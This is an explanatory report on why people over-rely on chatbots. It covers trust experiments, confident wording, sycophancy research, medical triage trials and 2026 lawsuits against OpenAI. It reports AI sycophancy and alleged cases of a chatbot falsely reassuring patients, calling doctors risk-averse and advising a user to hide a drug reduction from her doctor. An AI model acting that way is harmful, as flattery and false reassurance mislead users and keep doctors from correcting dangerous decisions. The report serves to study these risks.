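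Users who miss errors can come to trust a chatbot too much, because an unnoticed error counts as a success. Suppose the chatbot is right 75% of the time and the user notices only a third of its mistakes. About 92% of its answers then seem right, and trust settles at 0.79, which is more than the chatbot deserves. The same person can therefore react just as strongly to failure in both cases, yet trust a company chatbot too little when it openly breaks down and an LLM too much when its errors are hard to see.

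The rule leaves out a lot. It uses one level of trust for the whole chatbot, whereas participants in the bank experiments rated each task separately. It also applies only if the user keeps coming back, because someone who leaves after the third failure never sees the nine successes.

### Trust over longer use

Studies that follow LLM users over time are still scarce. *Tailored to you* (2026) found that over successive sessions, people came to see a chatbot as more competent and useful, whichever version they used. They also felt closer to it and told it more about themselves. The study was about personalisation and was not designed to make the chatbot fail, so it shows how trust can grow in ordinary use but not how repeated errors affect it.

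Bouyzourn and Birch (2025) surveyed university students for *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* and found that frequent users trusted ChatGPT more, while students who said they understood how LLMs work trusted it less. Frequent use may build trust, but people who already trust a chatbot will also use it more, and those it has failed may have stopped using it. Overall trust correlated most strongly with confidence in ChatGPT's ability to supply references, which was a known weakness.

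*Verification Without Distrust* (2026) argues that reliance depends more on recent errors and context than on any stable attitude. That would help explain why trust returned so quickly in the bank experiments, and why students who had just given Tobi lower ratings invested more in the last round. It would also mean a user's caution after an error may not last long.

People can also misjudge how cautious they are. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study, some participants who said they checked everything an LLM produced accepted its summaries uncritically. The researchers suggest comparing survey answers with chat logs. Logs covering several months could also show how often people return to a chatbot after it fails, and whether they ask it for the same kind of help.

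## Why do people accept wrong answers from a chatbot?

Users trust a chatbot less after a failure they can see, at least until it completes another task. But a plausible wrong answer, like the one Air Canada's chatbot gave Jake Moffatt, leaves their trust unchanged because they have no sign that anything went wrong.

Ibrahim and colleagues group the causes of over-reliance by whether they come from the model, the system built around it or the user. Model factors include confident wording, a human-like manner and a tendency to agree with or flatter the user (sycophancy). System factors are features of the interface, such as whether it shows how certain an answer is. User factors include limited time, lack of expertise and past experience with chatbots. All of these can affect users' judgments of how likely the chatbot is to be right, how well they would do alone and how much is at stake.

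It is unclear how often over-reliance does harm outside the laboratory. Ibrahim and colleagues had three LLMs classify 1,339 incidents from 2015 to 2025 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. All three models labelled 147 (11%) as over-reliance. One of the researchers classified 100 incidents by hand and agreed with the models on 78. The count covers every kind of AI and only failures that somebody noticed and reported, so we can't use it to estimate how often chatbot users accept wrong answers.

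### Confident wording and longer answers

LLMs can write a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that readers take a statement with no hedge as a confident one. Training may make this worse, because developers train models partly on people's ratings of answers, and raters often prefer confident answers whether or not they are correct.

An LLM's internal probabilities contain information about which answers are likely to be right, but users normally see only the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of that information reaches users. They asked 301 people in the US to read an LLM's answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions and estimate the probability that each answer was right.

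The researchers then calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer got a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5, and always telling right answers from wrong ones would score 1. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60.

A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, one of the models tested, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third version gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The discrimination score, which measures that ability, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

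The researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Those models are also old, so people would probably overestimate a current model by less on everyday questions. The effect of length is more likely to persist, because the comparison didn't depend on one set of answers being better than another.

Participants did respond sensibly to expressions of doubt, giving lower ratings when an explanation began with "I am not sure". Some interface remedies rely on such wording for this reason. But a model's estimate of its certainty can be biased. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six recent models in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* and found that the models assigned up to 26% more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers attributed to the user. Someone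 who asks a chatbot whether it is sure may therefore get an inflated estimate.

### Human-like manner and agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that empathy and follow-up questions can make a chatbot seem more competent. The experiments with the bank's chatbot and with Tobi give this some support, but neither measured whether a human-like manner made people accept more wrong answers.

The evidence on sycophancy is stronger. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One test, reported in the 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, used 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum members had voted that every one of these writers was in the wrong, but on average 51% of the models'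 answers were that the writer was not at fault.

The team then tested how such agreement affects people. In one experiment, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one less ready to agree. After eight rounds of conversation, those who used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Even so, they rated its replies 9% higher for quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

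Participants apparently had trouble recognising sycophantic replies, which they rated about as objective as non-sycophantic ones, according to Fortune (2026). Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, told Stanford Report (2026) that users know models flatter them but don't realise that this flattery makes them more self-centred and morally dogmatic. The Decoder reports that neither a neutral, machine-like tone nor telling participants that the reply came from an AI reduced the effect. In these experiments, then, agreement mattered more than a human-like manner.

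The "dependence" in the paper's title mostly means that people said they were willing to return, which is weaker evidence than a record of them doing so. The experiments also don't measure over-reliance in the strict sense, because personal disputes have no agreed right answer. But the same thing could easily happen with facts. A tenant who misreads a lease and asks a chatbot to confirm that reading may get what looks like a second opinion, and so have less reason to check.

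Sycophancy may also be hard to remove. Cheng and colleagues note that developers have little incentive to reduce a trait that brings users back, and that training on users' ratings can reinforce it.

### Past success and faith in AI

A general-purpose assistant that correctly answers 20 easy questions about pensions may still get an unusual but important one wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research showing that people struggle to predict how well an LLM will do in one area from its successes and failures in another. Users who trust an assistant as a whole, rather than for particular tasks, are especially likely to misjudge this.

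There is little direct evidence that chatbots' success on easy tasks causes people to over-rely on them for harder ones. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people relied heavily on LLMs from the start, and a good record did little to increase that reliance. Many people may already have a favourable view of AI that has little to do with their own experience of it.

Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) found in *Trust and reliance on AI* that merely knowing advice came from an AI led people to over-rely on it. In an experiment with real payoffs, participants followed AI advice even when it contradicted the available information and their own assessment. This often left them worse off and sometimes affected third parties.

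Schreck, Klingbell and Grüzner (2023), in *Overtrust in Algorithms*, describe an earlier plan for this research, based on a trust game. In each round, a player either keeps some money or hands it all to a stranger. Money handed over triples, and the stranger then keeps everything or returns half. A player who hands over £10 gets back either £15 or nothing, so on average this pays off only if the stranger returns half more than two-thirds of the time. In one round, the player receives advice based on the stranger's past choices and learns that it comes from either an AI or an expert.

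Players in such a game have no track record to judge the adviser by, and nobody can be certain what the stranger will do. Following advice against their own judgment therefore suggests over-reliance but does not prove that they made a mistake. The effect of the AI label may also depend on the wording. Schreck and colleagues cite research in which changing only the descriptions of a human and an algorithmic adviser reversed people's willingness to follow the algorithm.

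### Effort and time pressure

People often accept a wrong answer that they could have corrected with some thought. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave participants seven short reasoning problems, each with an intuitive but wrong answer. Most participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had set to answer some problems correctly and to give the intuitive wrong answer to others.

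In the first experiment, which had 359 participants, people without a chatbot got 45.8% of the problems right. People with one got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. They opened the chat for just over half of the problems, and when they did, they followed wrong advice about 80% of the time. They were also more confident (77%) than people working alone (65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

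The 80% figure overstates how much the chatbot misled people, because some would have given the same intuitive wrong answers without it. The drop in accuracy from 46% to 32% measures the harm better, though it includes people who never opened the chat.

Shaw and Nave found little sign that time pressure increased reliance on the chatbot in their second experiment, with 485 people, though they had expected it to. A limit of 30 seconds per problem cut unaided accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. But people who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong advice about as often with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%), and people didn't consult it more often under the limit. Those with unlimited time already accepted most wrong answers, so they may have been doing little checking that a deadline could prevent. A deadline could matter more in real work, where checking an answer may mean finding and reading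 a document.

Motivation and feedback made a larger difference. In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned $0.20 for each right answer, with a chance of a $20 prize, and learned after each problem whether they were right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others, and were also slightly more likely to follow good advice. At least some over-reliance therefore comes from a lack of effort or feedback rather than a lack of ability. Because the same participants received both money and feedback, it is unclear how much each contributed. Even this group followed most of the wrong advice, and ordinary users rarely get such prompt feedback.

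### What careful users did differently

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied how people work when they miss a chatbot's errors. They recorded the mouse and keyboard activity of 77 people, recruited from two universities, who did three tasks with an LLM they had seeded with plausible misinformation.

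Participants ranked 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word scientific article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. They could check the LLM's answers against common sense in the first task, the article in the second and a web search in the third. The researchers planted 11 errors in the article summary and 20 in the travel advice, including wrong admission prices and places that are not in Copenhagen. They measured over-reliance in these two tasks as the share of planted errors that remained in a participant's final work. For the ranking, they compared each participant's performance with and without the LLM.

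| Task | High over-reliance | Low over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Survival ranking | Went back to the LLM's answer for each item | Read the LLM's answer, then ranked the items independently |
| Article summary | Scrolled quickly and copied or pasted long blocks | Read the task first and edited specific passages |
| Trip planning | Copied and pasted 5 or 6 times a minute, often whole paragraphs | Copied and pasted 1 to 3 times a minute and sometimes edited the text |

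Some people with high over-reliance did have doubts. In the ranking task, a group of nine paused, then typed and retyped questions to the LLM, such as "But there is no air on the moon?" Another participant described discussing a disagreement with the LLM until "it convinced me". These people suspected an error but raised their doubts with the LLM that had made it. However, the researchers had instructed the LLM to defend its errors. An ordinary chatbot may sometimes correct itself when a user objects.

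The patterns are correlations, and most appeared in only one task. Someone who pastes whole paragraphs may be short of time or uninterested in the experiment, and making them paste less might not help them notice errors. Liu and colleagues say they have too little data to build a model that predicts over-reliance.

### When is it worth checking?

Checking every answer would take away much of the benefit of using a chatbot. On average, a check is worth making if:

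error probability × chance that checking finds the error × loss avoided > cost of checking

Suppose a chatbot's answer to a tax question has a 5% chance of being wrong, checking it would catch an error 80% of the time, and acting on a wrong answer would cost £10,000. The check is worth up to 0.05 × 0.8 × £10,000 = £400, which could pay for some of an accountant's time. For a restaurant recommendation, where a bad answer would waste £20, the same check would be worth only 80p.

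The rule assumes that a check never leads someone to reject a right answer. If it did so for 2% of right answers, at the same cost of £10,000 each, the expected loss would be 0.95 × 0.02 × £10,000 = £190, and the check would then be worth £210.

Users can misjudge every term in the rule:

- **Error probability.** Confident wording and long explanations make an error seem less likely. Users may also judge by the chatbot's record on easier questions, when what matters is the chance of an error in this particular answer.
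- **Chance of finding the error.** Rereading an answer mainly tests whether it sounds plausible, and a plausible error will pass. Asking the same chatbot again is also a weak check. Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, warn that an LLM may misrepresent the sources it cites, so a citation is of little use as a check unless the user opens it.
- **Loss avoided.** Users may not know what is at stake, like the tenant with the invalid eviction notice. People may also give too little weight to losses that fall on others.
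- **Cost of checking.** The effort is immediate and certain, while the loss is uncertain and may come months later. A user in a hurry can easily give the effort too much weight. Some checks are also cheaper than users expect, such as reading one page of official guidance.

Employers can also influence whether staff check a chatbot's answers. Staff who are paid for speed earn less if they stop to check, while much of the harm from an error falls on the firm or its customers. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) identifies common incentive structures as a cause of over-reliance on AI. In its experiment with 180 people, a redesigned incentive significantly reduced over-reliance, but the results also showed that badly designed incentives can worsen performance.

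### When accepting the answer is reasonable

People who accept some wrong answers may still be following a sensible policy. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best choice. If a person working alone is right 60% of the time and a chatbot is right 90% of the time, accepting every answer makes the person right 90% of the time. Overruling the chatbot improves on this only if the person is right more often than the chatbot in the cases where they overrule it.

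When participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues chose a different answer from the LLM's, they were right 33% of the time, while the LLM was right on 39% of the same questions. Expertise doesn't guarantee a better result. Sadeddine and colleagues cite a randomised study in which ChatGPT's diagnostic reasoning was better than that of doctors who used it.

Relying on a chatbot is also more reasonable when no expert is available. Someone who can't afford a lawyer may otherwise have only a guess or a page of search results, and a chatbot that is right nine times out of ten could be a large improvement. But that doesn't mean they should act on every answer. If a mistake would be serious and waiting is safe, they may do better to wait, or to start with a step they can undo.

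Checking is less valuable when a model is more accurate. If the chance of an error in the tax example fell from 5% to 1%, the check would be worth £80 instead of £400, and many users could reasonably skip it. But Ibrahim and colleagues argue that as models improve, their output becomes more convincing, which makes the remaining errors harder to detect. A check that once found 80% of errors may find fewer.

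Users may also stop checking answers too soon. If a chatbot gets 5% of answers wrong and the user's checks catch 80% of those errors, 1% of answers stay wrong. If a better model gets 2% wrong and the user stops checking, 2% stay wrong, twice as many as before. The user avoids the work of checking, but for a £10,000 decision the extra errors cost an average of £100 per answer.

This loss of vigilance is well known from older forms of automation and plausible with chatbots, but none of these experiments followed the same users as their chatbot became more accurate. By the same sum, at an error rate of 2%, a check that finds 80% of errors is still worth £160 for the tax question but only 32p for the restaurant, which suggests that users could drop the restaurant check first.

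## What happens when the public turns to chatbots for medical advice?

OpenAI reported in January 2026 that 40 million people ask ChatGPT about health every day, according to ARY News' *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026), a Reuters story. Some of them may fail to get good advice from the chatbot, and others may follow bad advice. The best experimental evidence mostly concerns the first problem.

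### A trial with 1,298 people

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 adults in the UK up to two medical scenarios each from a set of ten. Each scenario described the symptoms, habits and medical history of a patient at home, along with some irrelevant details. The underlying conditions ranged from a common cold to a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs) and a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

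Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions they would consider, and the researchers combined their lists. A response counted as correct on conditions if it named at least one condition on the combined list.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three LLMs or to a control group. The LLMs were GPT-4o, which many ChatGPT users had at the time, Llama 3, which anyone can download and adapt, and Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 responses.

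When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the LLMs, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of responses and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%.

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the other three groups, which implies that a little under half of its responses named one. The four groups did not differ significantly in how well they chose the level of care. About 43% of all responses were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

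Choosing the right level of care usually matters more for a patient's safety than knowing the diagnosis, because someone with a bleed around the brain can go to hospital without knowing what it is called. The chatbots failed to help people choose the right level of care, but they did not make those decisions significantly worse.

### Where the good advice got lost

The transcripts show that some of the relevant conditions disappeared during the conversation and others between the conversation and the final answer.

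| Share that named a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, about 26 percentage points were lost because no relevant condition appeared in the model's replies to the participant. At least another 34 points were lost because the participant left out a relevant condition that did appear.

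Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the information the model needed, and the participant added more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. Doctors interview patients because patients often don't know which symptoms matter. Several participants also asked narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the model was likely to suggest.

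The loss could be larger in real life, because participants had a complete written description in front of them. A patient has to notice the symptoms and put them into words, perhaps while frightened or in pain. But a patient also has more reason to keep asking than someone paid £2.25 for an experiment.

The models made mistakes too. Two participants sent very similar messages describing a subarachnoid haemorrhage, but one got advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In two other conversations, the model's first suggestion was correct, but it added wrong ones as the participant gave more details.

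The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were correct, so participants had to sort good suggestions from bad. Participants' final answers listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. That is only slightly better than picking at random from the models' suggestions, which would have been right about 34% of the time.

The scoring probably exaggerates this part of the loss. An answer counted as correct if it contained one match, and wrong conditions carried no penalty, so participants who listed fewer conditions had fewer chances to be right. The same rule would raise the score of a model that produced a long list when tested alone.

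Most of this looks like under-reliance or poor communication rather than over-reliance. But RAIR and RSR can't be used to separate these in the trial, because participants did not commit to an answer before they talked to the model. There were also signs of over-reliance. One participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others handled errors well, and one held back a symptom to test the model's suggestions.

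### Do people believe inaccurate medical answers?

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested whether people accept bad medical advice. They had an LLM answer 150 questions that patients had posted on HealthTap, a website where doctors reply. Four physicians rated the accuracy of each AI answer as "yes", "maybe" or "no". The researchers classed 56% of the answers as high accuracy. They classed the other 44% as low accuracy, generally because most of the ratings were "maybe" or "no".

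They then ran three experiments with 100 members of the public in each. Every participant read ten questions with answers, drawn at random from 30 doctors' answers, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy AI answers. In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer and were right about half the time, no better than chance. In the second, they imagined they were the patient and rated the answers without knowing the source.

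| Average rating | Doctor | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considered the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would seek medical attention (1 to 5) | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

The low-accuracy AI answers scored slightly above the doctors' answers in every row, but none of the differences was statistically significant. People's willingness to follow the answers also did not differ significantly among the three kinds. More worryingly, participants considered 87% of the low-accuracy AI answers valid, which suggests that most of them had little ability to spot the problems.

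It is less certain that they were wrong to trust those answers as much as the doctors'. When six other physicians rated the AI's and the doctors' answers without knowing who had written them, they found no significant difference in accuracy. The physicians who did know the source, three of the four who had originally judged the AI answers, rated the AI lower. Some answers may therefore have been labeled "low accuracy" partly because the judges knew that an AI had written them.

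In the third experiment, the researchers told participants that the answers came from a doctor, an AI or a doctor helped by an AI. The "doctor" label raised trust in the high-accuracy AI answers but not in the low-accuracy ones, a small sign that participants noticed some difference in quality. Shekar and colleagues measured only trust and intentions, and no participant had to act on the advice by taking medicine or deciding whether to go to hospital.

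### How often are the answers wrong?

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT that can use a person's medical records. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested its advice on how soon to seek care in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. Clinicians wrote 60 cases from 21 areas of medicine, and the team presented each in 16 versions, which produced 960 replies. Three physicians independently assigned each case to one of four levels, from non-urgent to emergency, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians' summary, *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*.

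ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 52% of the emergencies. For example, it advised patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, to seek care within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports that the chatbot did recognise classic emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis. But it got only 35% of the non-urgent cases right, and in most of the others it recommended unnecessary care.

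ChatGPT Health was much more likely to recommend less urgent care when a message played down the symptoms (odds ratio 11.7). People who hesitate to see a doctor often do this. They may describe a crushing pain as a bit of tightness, then take the chatbot's calm reply as confirmation that it isn't serious.

OpenAI responded that the test did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that the company continually updates the model, according to Pulse Today, a news site for British GPs. The first point is a fair objection to treating the 52% as an estimate of how many real emergencies the product misses, since a stress test deliberately includes difficult cases. But people do get diabetic ketoacidosis at home, and some of them will turn to a product that is open to the public.

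Another test, published in BMJ Open, covered general-purpose assistants. According to *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, researchers questioned ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, DeepSeek and Grok in February 2025. They asked each chatbot ten questions on each of five subjects, which were cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Daily Sabah's *Popular AI chatbots often give problematic health advice* reports that the researchers rated 49.6% of the 250 answers as problematic, including 30% that were "somewhat" problematic. That leaves about 20% that were highly problematic.

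The researchers chose subjects where misinformation is common and wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards misleading advice. One of them told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the aim was to put the models under "strain". The result therefore shows how chatbots answer loaded questions, which real users sometimes ask, but not that half of all their medical answers are bad. Developers have also replaced the models several times since.

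### What tests of the answers leave out

Neither test involved users, so neither can show how many people would have believed the answers, or what they would have done without them. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a group of people all have a real emergency, and let:

- g = the share who would seek emergency care without a chatbot
- q = the share whom the chatbot tells to seek it
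- f = the share who follow the chatbot, whatever it advises

If these are independent of each other, the share who seek emergency care after using the chatbot is f × q + (1 − f) × g. The chatbot changes the share by:

f × (q − g)

ChatGPT Health rated 48% of emergencies correctly in the stress test. If 80% of people with an emergency followed its advice and the rest did what they would have done anyway, its effect would depend on how many would have gone to hospital without it. If 60% would have gone, the chatbot would reduce that to about 50%, so about 10 more people in every 100 would stay at home. If only 30% would have gone, it would raise the share to about 44%. The chatbot could therefore harm one group and help another with the same error rate.

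Bean and colleagues give some reason to worry about the second group, since the control group in their study also underestimated urgency. But the calculation probably overestimates how well the chatbot performs for this group. People who would stay at home are likely to play down their symptoms, and ChatGPT Health gives less urgent advice when they do. For them, q may be well below 48%.

Exams and simulations don't reliably show how well real people will do with a chatbot either. Bean and colleagues tested their three models on 236 questions from medical licensing exams that matched the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while people who used it scored below 20% on the scenario. The team also had an LLM play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and they did well on different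 scenarios. A developer that tests its chatbot only in these ways can easily miss the problems its users will have.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Several people sued OpenAI in 2026 over medical advice from ChatGPT. Their complaints describe what may happen when someone relies on a chatbot for months, which no experiment has covered. The accounts below are allegations.

Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, filed suit in San Francisco in July 2026. He had dizzy spells and unstable blood pressure. According to the complaint, as summarised in the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*, GPT-4o told him from June 2024 that he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate. Quartz (2026) reports that the chatbot allegedly told him to stay at home and rest in a recliner, and that he would need professional attention only after another eight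 to ten episodes.

Winters later asked about tenderness in his groin, and the chatbot replied that it was probably not dangerous. The next day he went into hospital with a pulmonary embolism that nearly killed him. The complaint claims that his doctors blamed the embolism on lack of movement. It also claims that ChatGPT at first advised him to consult a professional but eventually stopped, and that after he left hospital it urged him to skip the rehabilitation his doctors had recommended.

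OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said ChatGPT is not a doctor and nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care. He also said treating chatbots as "the whole story" behind people's medical decisions oversimplifies the problem. Winters wants damages and an order requiring ChatGPT to end a conversation when someone needs immediate medical help. He has also asked the court to halt the rollout of ChatGPT Health until outsiders have audited its safety, according to ARY News.

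The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, sued OpenAI on October 27, 2026. Wan had epilepsy and took 400 milligrams a day of lamotrigine, which had cut her seizures to a few a month. After Amazon told her it was eliminating her job, she worried that the drug was affecting her speech and would hurt her in interviews. The complaint alleges that in January 2026 GPT-4o drew up a plan to reduce her dose to zero in about 25 days and later sped up the reductions, according to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026).

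Wan saw a doctor on January 29. The complaint says that ChatGPT had advised her not to mention the reduction, and that it praised her for declining a blood test that would have measured the drug. She died on about February 12. The medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. A test after her death found 0.64 micrograms of lamotrigine per millilitre of blood. The laboratory's normal range for patients on the drug was 3 to 14.

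This suit has stronger evidence of what the chatbot wrote than most such suits, because The New York Times reviewed more than 270,000 messages between Wan and ChatGPT. Wan raised concerns about the process in them at least 158 times. The chatbot occasionally told her to talk to her doctors and trust them, but usually did not, according to WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026). When she said that she distrusted her doctors, it suggested that they were being risk-averse. Her last message was about pain in her head, and the chatbot replied that the pain was "not dangerous", according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died*.

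The messages can't prove that the advice caused her death. People with epilepsy sometimes die this way while taking their medication, and Wan might have reduced her dose without a chatbot. OpenAI's response described the case as "incredibly heartbreaking". The company said that Wan had been using an older ChatGPT model and that newer ones are better at recognising urgent situations. By the end of October 2026, no court had ruled on the family's claims.

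Two more suits concern drugs. In May 2026, the parents of Sam Nelson, who was 19, alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him to take Xanax for nausea caused by kratom, a herbal product with opioid-like effects. He died in May 2025 after combining the two drugs with alcohol, according to Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026). David Rosenthal, a Washington state man who went into hospital with mental health problems, alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications and doses and reassured him when he ignored his doctor, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*.

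We can't estimate from these cases how often chatbots injure people, because only people who were seriously harmed have a reason to sue. Users who got to hospital in time because of ChatGPT's advice would not appear in a complaint. The Winters and Wan suits also both involve GPT-4o, a model known for agreeing too much with its users. OpenAI withdrew one update to it for that reason in 2025, and removed the model from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026.

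### When trust leads to injury

Misplaced trust in a medical answer usually does no harm, because the illness passes or a doctor later corrects the mistake. Judging from the lawsuits and the triage test, four conditions make injury more likely.

In experiments by Jones and colleagues, people relied less on a bad adviser once they learned that its answers were wrong. Patients with urgent conditions have less time to learn this. Someone with a mild rash can follow a wrong answer for a week, see that it hasn't worked and try something else, but someone with a pulmonary embolism or diabetic ketoacidosis may not discover the error until they collapse.

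A chatbot depends on what the user mentions, and in the trial by Bean and colleagues, more than half of the sampled conversations began with important information missing. Long use doesn't necessarily solve this. Winters consulted ChatGPT for months, but it could not examine his leg or order a scan. A long history can make matters worse if the chatbot uses an early wrong diagnosis to explain each new symptom.

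False reassurance from a chatbot does more damage than a false alarm, because a person who stays home and delays care may have nobody to correct the mistake. A false alarm wastes the user's time and perhaps money, but the doctor they see can correct it. Unnecessary visits also take up appointments that other patients need.

**Changes to medication without supervision.** Stopping a drug can be dangerous even if the schedule looks reasonable. The US label for lamotrigine advises reducing the dose over at least two weeks, so a 25-day plan was not obviously too fast, at least before the alleged changes to it. But Wan lacked someone to judge whether she should stop at all, measure the drug in her blood and act on her symptoms. She had doubts but took them to the chatbot that had made the plan, much as some participants did in the experiments by Liu and colleagues.

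Sycophancy makes all of these problems worse, especially when the user already wants to avoid hospital or stop a drug. Occasional reminders to see a doctor don't help much when thousands of other messages suggest the opposite.

### Newer models and people without a doctor

Participants in the trial by Bean and colleagues used chatbots between August and October 2024, and current models are far more capable. The researchers expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but said it was unclear whether their users would do better. The test of ChatGPT Health can't show whether they do, because it used a 2026 product but no real patients. Finding out whether the gap has narrowed would require repeating the trial with current models.

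More medical knowledge would probably not be enough to close the gap. Llama 3 scored best of the three models when tested alone and Command R+ scored worst, yet Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition slightly more often in conversation. The differences in conversation were within the margin of error, but they don't suggest that the model that scored best alone was the most useful to people. A chatbot that asked about missing symptoms, as a doctor does, could recover some of the first loss. Ending with a single clear recommendation on where to go could recover some of the second, though a clear recommendation is more dangerous when it is wrong.

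There is little evidence that chatbots improve the public's health. In the second experiment by Shekar and colleagues, participants rated how well they understood the answers, giving the AI's an average of about 4.5 out of 5 and the doctors' about 4.0. According to the AAFP summary, which is guidance from a professional body rather than a trial result, chatbots are helpful for low-stakes tasks such as explaining medical jargon, summarising test results and preparing questions for an appointment. A doctor usually remains involved in those tasks, so an error is less likely to go uncorrected.

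Bean and colleagues also note that many patients now report that an LLM diagnosed them correctly. These accounts have the same weakness as the lawsuits, since people share them because the outcome was remarkable. Neither the trial nor the experiments by Shekar and colleagues tracked participants' actual health.

Chatbots could most benefit people who can't easily see a doctor. Everyone in the trial lived in a country with a public health service, and the control group could consult the service's website. People with neither are more like those in the calculation above who would otherwise stay at home, and even a mediocre chatbot can be an improvement for them. However, advice to go to hospital helps little if someone can't get there or can't pay, and a person without a doctor has nobody to notice when the chatbot is wrong. A trial among such patients would need to record whether they got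 care and recovered, as well as whether they named the right condition.

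## Do doctors rely on chatbots appropriately?

Doctors can catch many errors that a patient would miss. But in experiments, they still follow some of an LLM's wrong advice and reject a good deal of its correct advice.

### Forty-six doctors, before and after advice

Chanda and colleagues tested 46 doctors from 21 countries who treat skin conditions. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice dermatology questions. After answering each one alone, the doctor saw the answer from CORA, an LLM-based system, along with the passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook. The doctor rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own answer.

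Across 736 decisions, doctors' average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the chatbot's advice. Of the 46 doctors, 37 improved and one got worse. They changed 110 of their answers from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. The share of useful advice they accepted (RAIR) was almost the same as the share of harmful advice they resisted (RSR).

| | Doctor first wrong, CORA right | Doctor first right, CORA wrong |
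|---|---|---|
| Cases | 171 | 48 |
| Ended with the right answer | 110 (RAIR 64.3%) | 31 (RSR 64.6%) |
| Ended with a wrong answer | 61 | 17 |

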